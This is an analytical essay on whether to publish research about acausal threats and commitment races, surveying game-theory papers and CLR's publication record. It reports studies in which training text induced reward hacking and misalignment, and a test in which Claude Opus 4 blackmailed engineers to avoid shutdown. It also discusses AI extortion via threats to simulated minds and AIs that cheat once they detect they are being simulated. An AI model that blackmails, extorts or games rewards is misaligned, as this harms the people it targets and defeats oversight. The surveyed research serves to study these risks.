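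If 20% of players commit early, 4% of games end in a crash and the average payoff is 2.72. At 50%, a quarter of games end in a crash and the average payoff falls to 2. Publication could do real damage by raising the share from 20% to 50%. A reader who thinks more than half of the others will commit early does better to wait. But a reader who expects opponents to notice the commitment in time no longer has this reason to wait, because a visible commitment beats anyone who has not yet made one.

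The effect therefore depends on whether AI systems could make commitments that others can verify. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post on CLR's website, Leskelä (2020) defined commitment ability as the ability to give others a model of one's future behaviour that matches one's own model or genuine intentions. She compared several ways AI systems might achieve this and looked for weaknesses in each, but did not offer a formal model or an experiment.

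The simplest way for AI systems to learn of each other's commitments is to read each other's code. Leskelä doubted that this would work for systems built like current ones, whose inner workings are opaque. People still can't fully explain the behaviour of a nematode worm, which has only 302 neurons. An AI might later redesign itself to be easier to read, but it could secretly change something in its environment first, and this would take others a lot of effort to rule out.

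Alternatively, the systems could jointly build a much more powerful arbitrator to judge whether each is sincere. It would not have to punish anyone, but running it might take more resources than the agreements were worth. They could also rely on chains of trust. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they share a history, A and C might deal with each other through B. Leskelä considered this only a rough sketch.

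Leskelä's analysis suggests that early AI systems might be poor at making credible commitments even if they were better than people at most other things. If so, an AI that altered its own code to stand firm might gain nothing because nobody believed it, and it would still end up in conflict with any rival that had done the same. Being able to bind oneself without being able to prove it is thus dangerous, although an agent that understood this would have little reason to bind itself. Leskelä noted that better commitment ability could make peaceful agreements more stable but would also make threats more feasible.

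A commitment may fail to influence the other side even if they believe it. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example in which player B truthfully reveals what he will do if a cautious player A moves left. A then moves left instead of right, and B's payoff rises from 2 to 3. With slightly different payoffs, A moves right despite the same revelation, because moving left still guarantees A less. Someone who learns the general principle therefore also needs to know a good deal about a particular target to influence it.

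### Learning to make commitments conditional

A conditional commitment can remove the conflict in Chicken. Suppose Alice commits to yield if Bob has made the same conditional commitment, and to stand firm if he has not. If Bob makes it, both yield and each gets a payoff of 3. If he does anything else, Alice stands firm and he can get at most 1. Without such commitments, mutual yielding is unstable because either driver could get 4 instead of 3 by standing firm.

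Computer programs that can read each other can each commit to cooperating only if the other does. In a construction that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004, each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

However, players often have private information, which also causes conflicts. CLR researchers DiGiovanni and Clifton extended the theory to such cases in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), later revised as *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). Each player in their model has some private information and submits a device that can examine the other players' devices. The device determines how its owner acts and whether the owner's information is disclosed to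 each of the other players.

Two countries on the verge of war over some territory illustrate the problem. Country 1 offers a split, and country 2 accepts it or fights. Country 1 does not know whether country 2 is strong or weak. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could then attack.

Suppose, for example, that the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. A strong country 2 expects 0.7 from war and a weak one expects 0.3. If country 1 thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below two thirds, its best offer is 0.3, which a strong country 2 rejects. War then gives country 1 an expected 0.1 and country 2 an expected 0.7. Both would do better if country 1 kept 0.2 of the territory and country 2 got 0.8, but country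 2 can't safely prove its strength, so country 1 has no reason to offer that much.

A conditional device solves this problem by letting country 2 disclose its strength only if country 1's device is committed to making a suitable offer and not exploiting the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general result of this kind, called a folk theorem. The players can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, as long as each expects at least as much as she could secure if the others pooled their private information, hid it from her and did their best to punish her. Some outcomes are efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without making someone else worse off, and the players can reach every efficient outcome that meets this condition.

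They also give a way to implement such devices without requiring exact copies, building on a program by Caspar Oesterheld. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. The small chance of cooperating outright keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. In the version with private information, someone who submits a different program can gain at most the highest payoff in the game multiplied by (1 − ε)⁻² − 1. With ε at 1%, that is about 2% of the highest payoff.

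The theorem shows that peaceful outcomes are possible, but not that conditional commitments make conflict less likely. In Chicken, its condition requires only that each driver get at least 1, so it covers both the outcome in which each gets 3 and the one in which Alice gets 4 and Bob gets 1. Two drivers could both learn to commit conditionally and still crash because they had different outcomes in mind. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this problem. Clifton had already discussed it publicly, for AI systems that different people deploy, in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020).

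Conditional commitments can also make things worse while only some players use them. A driver who has already committed to standing firm gets 4 against an ordinary opponent who sees the commitment. If the opponent instead has the conditional commitment described above, both drivers get 0. The conditional commitment prevents this only if the first driver foresees it before committing.

The practical requirements are also demanding. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough, and that separately developed systems might be unable to verify each other's devices. Sharing code could also expose the secrets a device is supposed to protect. They suggest placing copies of the two systems in a sealed box, where the copies could read each other in full but report only what the devices permit. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*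 (2025), a paper on training agents to make commitments, also warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites tests in which language-model agents that could read each other's programs showed both cooperation and deception.

### What designers can learn

The designer of an AI system has to decide whether others should be able to predict it and whether it should try to predict them. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what the other will do. It finds that simulation can help both players, help only one of them or harm both.

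In the main example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice has $100,000 and considers letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI is honest, she and the company each make $25,000. If it isn't, the company takes everything, so Alice refuses. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first, there is a new equilibrium in which the AI cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that sufficiently cheap simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both sides in a broad class of games where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle.

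Chicken is not a game of that kind. If Alice is paid to simulate Bob, she always does, and Bob can safely commit to standing firm because he knows she will find out and yield. She then gets 1 and he gets 4. Kovařík and colleagues say that the effect on the simulator in such games can be bad, neutral or good, depending on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. With the payoffs used here it is never good, because Alice would have got 4, 2 or 1 in the equilibria of the original game. An AI that always examines its rivals may therefore be easier to exploit than one that can't examine them.

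Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of the paper's examples, two people could start a business worth 100 to each, and one would then protect the profits with a four-letter password. If the other partner tried to guess it, they would almost certainly fail and go to jail. But if they could easily simulate the choice of password, they would steal the money, so the business never starts.

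These results assume that the simulator predicts even the outcomes of the other player's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, so Alice learns only how likely Bob's robot is to take each action. In a similar game, honesty would earn each of them $20,000, while cheating would cost Alice $100,000. Bob is then tempted to submit a robot that is honest only slightly more than 83% of the time, just enough for Alice to trust it once she has paid for the simulation. But at that rate the simulation isn't worth its cost, so she doesn't pay for it and they don't cooperate.

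Cooperation can return if Alice can trust Bob partially, by choosing a safer arrangement with smaller profits. Bob then has to keep his robot honest about 88% of the time, or she will switch to that arrangement. A designer who knows this might add a limited form of trust rather than just make an AI easier to inspect. This defensive knowledge is fairly specific, but using it requires knowing which game the AI will face and controlling its design before it makes irreversible commitments. The simulated AI must also behave as it would in reality. An AI that could detect a simulation might cooperate there and cheat afterwards.

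None of this work measures how publication changes behaviour. But designers can use its defensive lessons only if they read it and are able to act on it, which is a reason to publish it openly.

### How much was already public

CLR lists Kokotajlo's post among the publications on its website. He led a public online meetup about commitment races in February 2021, and dozens of later posts link to his post. Leskelä's post appeared on CLR's site and on a public forum as *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*. DiGiovanni and Clifton presented their work at an academic workshop and then at a major AI conference. Emery Cooper began work on *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), a paper about programs that simulate each other, while employed at CLR.

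CLR therefore treated the general problem of commitment races as safe enough to discuss publicly. Its researchers explained how commitments could make threats more effective, and published mathematical conditions under which AI systems could use commitments and disclosure to cooperate. Whatever CLR withheld about threats must have been narrower, such as a particular application or an assessment of which threats were most worrying.

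## Whether public discussion could prompt future threats

An account of the most worrying threats might suggest to a reader which threats to make. This would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, and CLR has cited the salience of s-risks as a reason for caution. The reader could be a person who wants to extort someone, or an AI system, since developers train language models on public internet text, including papers and forum posts about AI safety.

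Publication can cause harm by prompting new threats only if several things happen. A potential threatener must read the text, or a developer must train a model on it. The text must make some kind of threat more salient and lead the threatener to make a threat it would not otherwise have found or chosen. The threat must also work, or the threatener must expect it to. A threatener that wrongly expects success may do more damage than one that succeeds, because the target refuses and the threatener may then carry out the threat.

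A discussion of acausal threats should be withheld only on account of the risk that publishing it would add. If a threatener had a 99% chance of thinking of a threat anyway, publication can raise that chance by at most one percentage point. However, publication might also make a threatener who already had the idea more inclined to use it.

### Threats against simulated beings

Kat Woods, co-founder of the AI safety organisation Nonlinear, argued in December 2025 that the benefits of discussing s-risk threats openly far outweigh the risk of giving anyone ideas. She thought threats to make simulated beings suffer would move very few people. If someone told the president of the United States to obey or 10⁵⁰ simulated beings would be tortured for a billion subjective years, she argued, the president would dismiss the person as crazy. A single identifiable American victim, whose fate might affect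 the next election, would get far more attention. Some readers of philosophy might care about the simulated beings, but anyone willing to threaten these readers in this way could also target their families, careers or funding.

This is convincing about a human extorter today, because the weakest step is the last one, that the threat would work. Nobody can yet create a simulated mind and show that it suffers, so the threatener could not prove that the threat was real. Naming an enormous number of victims doesn't solve this problem, because anyone can name a bigger number, and the number is no evidence that the threatener can carry out the threat. If the threat named 10⁵⁰ victims and complying lowered the chance of the harm by only 10⁻⁴⁰, complying would save an expected ten billion lives, so a target who took this calculation literally would give up almost anything. But a target can reasonably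 believe such claims less the larger they get, or refuse to consider them at all.

Woods's argument is weaker when the target is not an ordinary person. A threatener needs only one target who has something it wants and who cares about simulated minds. That target might be an AI whose developers built it to care about all sentient beings. Such an AI would have no family or career to threaten, and vast suffering might be what it most wanted to prevent. A threatener with enough computing power might also be able to show that it could carry out the threat.

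### What a superintelligence would work out for itself

Woods next argued that a superintelligence needs no help from people to think of threats. She compared the worry that public discussion would give it ideas to a snail's fear of giving humans ideas about slime. She wrote that a superintelligence will have read the whole internet, and that threatening what someone cares about most is an ancient idea. People threatened one another with eternal torment thousands of years ago, and drug cartels and authoritarian governments threaten people's families today.

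A superintelligence will have read the internet, which is a reason not to bother hiding what is already public, but this doesn't apply to unpublished documents. The case for withholding those assumes that a superintelligence would not have found the threat without help. This is the weakest step in the argument, because an agent that knows what its target values and understands how commitments work can derive most of what it needs to make the threat.

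However, an AI that knows about a threat may not be inclined to make it. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, a 2025 essay, considers the objection that a sufficiently smart model would work out whatever its developers had filtered from its training data. The essay accepts that it might, but doubts that the model would then bias its behaviour towards what the missing text assumed about AI. Training a model on more mathematics than code makes it more mathematical without hiding code from it. Similarly, a superintelligence could work out that extortion is possible without wanting to practise it, and its early training might affect whether it wants to.

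A superintelligence would thus be easiest to influence before it became one, during its own training or that of the models it was developed from. There might also be a period when AI systems can carry out serious threats but are not yet able to think of every kind. That period has probably passed for the general idea of extortion, since models already resort to blackmail in tests. It could last longer for a specialised idea that few people have had.

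### Whether text about misbehaviour changes a model

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text (pretraining), then train it further to be a useful assistant (post-training). Researchers can test whether writing about bad AI behaviour encourages such behaviour by training a model on that writing during or just after pretraining and observing what the model does. They measure the text in tokens, each about three quarters of a word.

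*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025) reports an experiment that Hu, Wright and colleagues ran at the AI company Anthropic. They tested whether training a model on documents about reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way that violates its intent, changes how often the model does it. They generated one set of documents describing Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and another describing it as never doing so. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. One of the other models showed no increase after training on the first set, and Hu and colleagues did not know why.

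Realistic post-training removed almost all of the increase in the worst behaviours, such as deceiving the user and tampering with the tests used to grade code, though weaker effects on milder behaviours sometimes remained. Another experiment is more concerning. After post-training, several models showed very little tendency to seek reward. But when Hu and colleagues then trained them in a setting that encouraged reward hacking, the models previously trained on the first set of documents developed the tendency much more strongly than the others, which suggests that the documents had a lasting effect that ordinary tests did not detect.

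The first set of documents contained about 150 million tokens, and most of the change came within the first 59 million. Those 59 million tokens are equivalent to about 44,000 forum posts of 1,000 words each, all making the same claim about the same model. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a 2025 post responding to the experiment, pointed out that a small group of people could not plausibly write that much about any one threat.

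The internet already holds a great deal of writing about dangerous AI, though, and its combined effect might be larger. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios drawn from writing on AI safety and asked it to choose between a good action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. They had generated matching training documents for the scenarios based on articles, but not for those based on a textbook. The table gives the rate at which each version chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

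| What the model read about AI | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second row suggests that existing text does make models worse. But the filter removed about 9% of all documents, including general discussion of AI and fiction about evil machines, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from safety research. The third row is more relevant to whether to publish more. Tice and colleagues wrote an average of nearly 2,800 documents about misbehaviour for each article scenario, and the rate rose by six points. It did not rise in scenarios without matching documents.

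After post-training, the model that had read extra text on misbehaviour did better than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. However, they found lasting increases in misbehaviour when they added the negative text near the end of pretraining, so timing seems to matter. They did not test whether a much larger model would need proportionally more text for the same effect.

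In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training a model the size of o4-mini, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of the same documents. OpenAI then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code, without safety training. Reading about good or bad AI still made the expected difference on questions like those in the documents, though a smaller one. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the difference mostly disappeared.

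One reason may be that training on documents shapes what a model says more firmly than what it does. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave models of up to 110 billion parameters an invented job, choosing crews for trading ships. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who obey a charter of rules even when a cheaper crew is available. They then showed it 8,192 examples of the job in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured saving money, the figure fell to 13%, although the model could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation.

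They also found that describing a rule influenced behaviour less than documents that included demonstrations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reported a similar result with a 70-billion-parameter model. Training the model on about 200 million tokens that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not stop it from becoming more broadly misaligned when it learned to reward hack.

For a near-term model, the weakest step in the argument is from threats being salient to the model choosing to make them. A model may well read a post about threats and be able to describe it, but a modest amount of writing is unlikely to change what the model does after post-training. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading AI companies, which do not publish all the details of their training.

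### How far the results apply to extortion

Most of these experiments measured deception, cheating or power-seeking. Blackmail is the nearest thing to extortion that anyone has tested in this way. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers up to 96% of the time in a fictional scenario where it learned they planned to shut it down and had the chance to blackmail them. Anthropic's researchers, quoted in The Next Web (2026), blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

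That explanation fits the salience worry very well, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), a longer account of the same work, gives some evidence for it. Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of conversations and included no examples of the model using software tools on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned to expect of an AI in such a story. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* calls this possible mechanism role-play. In a related test about sabotage, an earlier Claude model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

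Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. They do not report an experiment that instead removed the stories about evil AI to see whether blackmail declined, so their account of where the behaviour came from remains an inference. Better training seems to have fixed this case, since Anthropic reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has blackmailed anyone in that evaluation.

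OpenAI's experiment also included a blackmail test. The model that had read about misbehaving AIs did worse than the one that had read about well-behaved AIs, which fits the worry. But both did substantially better than a model that had read neither set, which doesn't fit the simple version of it. OpenAI suggests that any extra text on the subject may have made alignment more salient. It also raises the possibility that such text makes models better at recognizing tests, in which case the improvement might not carry over to real use.

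None of this is a test of s-risk threats. In the blackmail scenarios, the researchers gave the model a motive, a target and something to threaten with. An AI that extorted someone by threatening simulated minds would have to find these for itself, make its commitment believable and be willing to spend resources on causing the harm. *Consider keeping your threat models private* proposed testing behaviours related to s-risks because, by its account, researchers in that field had kept many of their most worrying ideas out of training data. No published experiment seems to have tested such behaviours.

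The outcome is hard to predict. Obscure threats appear in few documents, which should limit their influence, but safety training is also less likely to cover them, and Anthropic's blackmail problem arose in such a gap. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related problem, which is that training could not correct a model that only pretends to be aligned, because it would behave identically to an aligned model during training. The paper also predicts that, if AI develops gradually, evidence about how current systems behave will shape their successors more than speculation about misaligned superintelligence will.

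*Consider keeping your threat models private* concluded that most discussion of AI threats can stay public, and recommended privacy for threats that are new, very hard to spot without specialist knowledge, or especially horrific. The last criterion is a poor guide here because every s-risk threat is especially horrific, so applying it would keep the whole subject private, including the parts everyone already knows. Novelty is a more useful criterion, since withholding a familiar idea changes very little. One commenter on the post looked into letting authors restrict a post to logged-in users, which might keep it out of training data while still letting other researchers read it.

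The experiment by Tice and colleagues also suggests a safer way to write about threats. Many of its helpful documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it. Explaining why an AI should neither make threats nor give in to them might therefore do more good than silence, though nobody has tested this for extortion.

### The case against a closed circle, and a reply

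Finally, Woods argued that a small, closed circle of people is unlikely to solve any complex risk. She did not think progress on s-risks had been massive or clear, and even if it had been, she would not want to stake so much on the judgement of a few researchers.

Computer security offers a partial parallel. In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) urge technology companies to share their analyses of what could go wrong with their products, after reviewing them and redacting anything unsuitable for release. Similar reasoning supports publishing an edited version of research on acausal threats over publishing nothing. But a company can usually fix a flaw in its software, sometimes before anyone else learns of it, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a future AI safe from extortion.

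Some research on reducing the harm from threats is already public. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to give language models a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to redirect threats towards something whose loss does little harm. One of its prompts tells a model to take a threatener's threat to burn some of his own money as seriously as the threat he would otherwise have made. If this works, the threatener can get the same response by threatening to burn money, and nobody else suffers if he does it. The model must ignore the new goal in every other situation, such as when a user asks it to translate a threat into French. Such research needs examples of threats, but ordinary ones are enough, so it is only a weak reason to publish the most disturbing scenarios.

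In a published reply to Woods, a respondent agreed that her points had merit but said that they were not new, that plausible counterarguments existed, and that it was unclear whether more openness would help or hurt. The respondent recommended keeping roughly the current level of caution, called her decision to post unilateralist, and advised her to first discuss her doubts privately with people who were more worried, because it is easier to hold an idea back than to withdraw it later. The respondent added that public debate may lean towards less caution, since arguing about whether an idea is dangerous often means discussing the details that cautious people want to avoid.

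Public debate is skewed when people who favor caution keep their arguments private. If ten people on each side have good arguments, and eight of the cautious ones keep quiet, a reader will see ten arguments for openness and two against. The absence of a published rebuttal to Woods is therefore weak evidence that she is right. But this skew doesn't show that the unpublished counterarguments are good, and outsiders have no way to weigh them. Some counterarguments also don't require dangerous detail. For example, one can point out that the target of a threat might be an AI, or that a model can know of a threat without being inclined to make it. Neither point requires describing a new threat.

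Woods answered that she had already spoken privately to several people and heard nothing that changed her mind, and she invited others to send counterarguments.

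## What the Center on Long-Term Risk withheld and published

Outsiders cannot read the private arguments for caution, but CLR's annual reviews show roughly how much research it withheld. In several of them, CLR acknowledged that much of its research was not public. Fear of doing harm was only one of the reasons it gave.

### The fear of harm

CLR wrote in a footnote to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* that much of its research "remains unpublished" because it considered raising the salience of s-risks "potentially harmful", which made its progress hard to review in public. It had given the same explanation a year earlier.

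CLR did not say whom the extra attention would harm, or how. It may have feared giving ideas to extortionists. That would fit the weight its 2019 research agenda gave to strategic threats, and its plan, in the same 2022 review, for one of its researchers to model how information hazards spread. But CLR also worried about drawing attention to terrible futures for a reason unrelated to extortion, which was that people who came to expect one might turn to violence. It had helped write guidelines about that danger in 2019. The footnote is therefore good evidence that CLR withheld work because it feared harm, but much weaker evidence that the harm was extortion.

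CLR wrote that it was also careful in how it communicated about s-risks, and so had few tools for reaching new people. It relied on individual contact instead. In 2022 it spoke with more than 150 people who might contribute to its work, and guessed that five to ten of them could be really valuable.

CLR still discussed s-risks publicly and explained the general idea on its website. It published a *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* and ran introductory fellowships. In a 2024 research agenda, since replaced, it said its main concern was AI systems deliberately creating suffering during conflicts with one another.

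### Unfinished and unwritten work

CLR seems to have kept much of its work internal because it was unfinished. *Our plans for 2020* (2019) reports that CLR circulated nine internal articles and working papers among participants in its research workshops in 2019. It held three workshops that year, one of which brought together 21 researchers from leading institutes and AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI. CLR did not give the papers' titles or say who received which. It listed nine public items for the same year, several of them by grantees or independent researchers, so the internal papers were a large part of what it produced.

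CLR did not describe the nine papers as dangerous. It listed among its mistakes for the year that it had fallen short of its goals for written work "for publication, or at least for sharing with peers", though it was satisfied with its internal drafts. It also publicly invited readers to get in touch if they wanted to comment on internal drafts. CLR could still have chosen who received them, but the invitation suggests that it did not regard its drafts in general as secret.

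CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* describes 2020 as a year of transition, devoted mostly to capacity building and internal progress "rather than public research dissemination". CLR hired six people for its research team, and the pandemic stopped its workshops. It expected to publish more in 2021, including a post introducing an alarming subject, how AI systems might develop a preference for creating suffering.

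The post was not among the twelve research reports that CLR listed in *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. Four of the twelve dealt with conflict or cooperation between AI systems, and most of the others dealt with forecasting AI progress. CLR explained that illness had kept a key staff member from working on malevolent actors for most of the year. An outsider who saw only that the promised post had not appeared could easily have mistaken this staffing problem for secrecy. In 2023 CLR published *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, on a closely related subject.

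CLR's backlog of unshared research had grown by 2022. Jesse Clifton led a group there that studied the causes of conflict between AI systems. CLR reported that a "significant majority" of the group's research that year had not reached its target audiences, mainly people working on AI safety and the long-term future. Much of it was unfinished work on evaluating language models and possible interventions. CLR planned to write summaries of the results for outside parties and to publish some of them.

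CLR could reach its intended readers without publishing. It could share a sensitive document privately with people it trusted, and it did send internal documents to individual researchers. If most of the group's work had still not reached them, the most likely explanation is the one CLR gave, that much of it wasn't ready.

Some work also went unpublished because researchers lacked time to write it up. Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo worked on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that acting well by distant agents' values is evidence that they act well by ours. CLR wrote that the two had accumulated many unpublished ideas. Some of this work was for internal use, but CLR conceded that it had been less successful than it would have liked at getting the work to its audience. Kokotajlo left for OpenAI during the year. His *ECL Big Deal?* appeared in the review's list of selected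 output as an unpublished Google Doc marked "forthcoming".

The same problem continued in 2023. Clifton (2023), by then CLR's executive director, wrote that most of that year's work on commitment races and safe Pareto improvements was non-public. He gave no reason in that passage, but further on he wrote that CLR had accumulated a lot of "research debt" and that its priority for the first half of 2024 would be to turn internal progress into something it could share. In 2023, three people had left and CLR had cut its planned budget for the year by 30%. CLR had also published on both subjects before and would do so again, so delay probably explains most of what was not public.

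CLR has not said how much of its work went unpublished for each reason, and the reasons can overlap. A researcher who suspects that a draft could do harm has less reason to finish it, so some work may have been left unfinished before anyone had to decide whether it was harmful or whether to publish it.

### The communication guidelines

In 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation, then CLR's parent organisation, also wrote guidelines on how people concerned about s-risks should discuss them in public. These guidelines address a danger other than threats.

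In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worried about readers who believe that the future will probably contain more bad than good and that people should always maximise expected value by their own judgement, whatever others think. If such a reader also took ideas literally and acted on them, he might conclude that human extinction would be an improvement and try to bring it about. Vollmer and colleagues thought that an attempt would probably fail or backfire, might increase suffering, and would disgrace everyone who worked on s-risks.

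Taking ideas seriously is central to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, so Vollmer and colleagues did not want to discourage it in general. They asked writers to spread less pessimism and to argue against acting on it unilaterally. They advised writers to discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks rather than how bad the future could be, to treat opposing views charitably, and to give context if they had to describe suffering vividly. Before publishing, writers should consider what their least sophisticated reader might conclude. If writers could not reconcile honesty with cooperation, Vollmer and colleagues wanted them to put honesty first.

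One suggestion by Vollmer and colleagues does resemble a policy of withholding. They said writers could share risky material with researchers as Google Docs or PDF files without putting it on the public internet. The foundation said it had used this method successfully to raise awareness of s-risks. Vollmer and colleagues considered text risky if it praised efforts to cause extinction, made the option of destroying the world salient, or suggested ways to do it. They did not discuss extortion, and they mentioned acausal reasoning only as another argument for cooperating with people who have different values.

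Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, wrote companion guidelines for organisations more concerned with human extinction. In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked them to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a future containing great suffering. He gave conflict between advanced AI systems as one possible cause. He also encouraged them to discuss how to prevent such outcomes with receptive audiences. Open Philanthropy, Bostrom and several other organisations and individuals endorsed the document.

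Half of the arrangement therefore encouraged more discussion of s-risks. That makes good sense if CLR wanted thoughtful people to take s-risks seriously without inspiring anyone to violence, but little sense if it thought any mention of the subject would help extortionists.

CLR also had reasons unrelated to information hazards to be careful in public. Vollmer and colleagues expected the arrangement to bring joint research retreats, better access to large donors and advice from senior researchers. CLR expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and in that context mentioned a two-year, $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy to its parent organisation.

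Both documents were semi-private at first. Readers had to ask for permission before passing either one on, and Beckstead noted that he had not intended his for publication. CLR later counted this among its mistakes for 2019. It had not sought feedback systematically enough, which left some people dissatisfied, and it now believed that publishing the full guidelines sooner would have been worth the time. The Effective Altruism Foundation announced that it was sharing both documents in *Plans for 2020*, a forum version of the same review. This was apparently around the end of 2019, some nine months after it had first drafted its own. A commenter thought the exchange required more of people focused on suffering than of the other side, and others took this criticism further.

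CLR had planned to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020 but postponed this. In 2021 it extended its commitment to them until at least the end of 2022 and planned a more thorough reassessment. It does not appear to have reported the result.

### What CLR published

CLR's *Research* page lists 139 outputs from 2009 to 2026. The total includes blog posts, work with outside collaborators and papers on subjects such as metaethics, so it is a poor measure of how much CLR published on threats. But CLR did publish a good deal on bargaining and acausal reasoning.

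The 2019 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out questions about how AI systems could make credible commitments and bargain without destructive conflict. It also covered experiments on existing learning systems, the behaviour of human overseers, and acausal reasoning. In its review for that year, CLR listed other subjects that it considered very important but had left out because they did not fit the agenda's scope. These included "nontechnical work on strategic threats", great power conflict, and rights for digital minds. CLR had no apparent reason to hide work on the last two, so the omission of strategic threats is little evidence that it was withholding research on them.

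In 2016, Caspar Oesterheld, who was working at CLR, proposed its best-known idea about threats, the surrogate goals described earlier. The idea stayed unpublished for about a year, although it was a defence against threats and so one of the easier things to release. Tobias Baumann described it publicly in a blog post in 2017, and his *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* was a runner-up for a prize in AI alignment. In 2021, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer published a formal treatment under the more general name of safe Pareto improvements.

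DiGiovanni, Clifton and their CLR colleague Nicolas Macé developed the same idea in a later, quite technical paper, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2025). They studied players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate when they would otherwise reach an outcome that is bad for everyone. Under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player always prefers to use renegotiation, and the players don't have to agree beforehand on which improvement to make. Under similar assumptions, if each player chooses the program that is best by their own beliefs, each is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. In the game of Chicken described earlier, that minimum is 1, compared with 0 for a crash. DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that renegotiation can't guarantee more than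 this minimum.

CLR's published acausal work is mostly about cooperation. Oesterheld introduced the idea behind ECL in a long paper in 2017. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, Oesterheld and others, argues that an altruist should often follow evidential decision theory even if she thinks causal decision theory is much more likely to be correct. Suppose an act directly does 1 unit less good than the alternative, but is evidence that a million similar agents elsewhere will each do 1 unit more good. If she gives evidential decision theory only a 1% chance of being right, the act is still better in expectation by 0.01 × 1,000,000 − 1 = 9,999 units. This assumes that she can compare the stakes under the two theories and that so many similar agents exist.

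A 2023 paper on the research page treats ECL as a bargaining problem among agents who cannot communicate and are unsure what the others value. It shows that they can reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals, which leaves open how they would all choose the same weights. The paper suggests that the Nash bargaining solution might be a natural one for them to settle on. It also calculates, in several simple examples, how the gains from cooperating shrink as an agent becomes less confident that the other exists. In 2024, CLR published a sceptical post arguing that humans and early AI systems may be correlated mainly with agents who already share their values. If so, they would have much less reason to compromise with anyone else.

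These publications explain much of the reasoning that an acausal threat would depend on, such as how one agent's choice can be evidence about another's. The research page lists nothing devoted to acausal threats themselves. CLR may have held such work back or found cooperation more useful to study.

### The turn to public research from 2025

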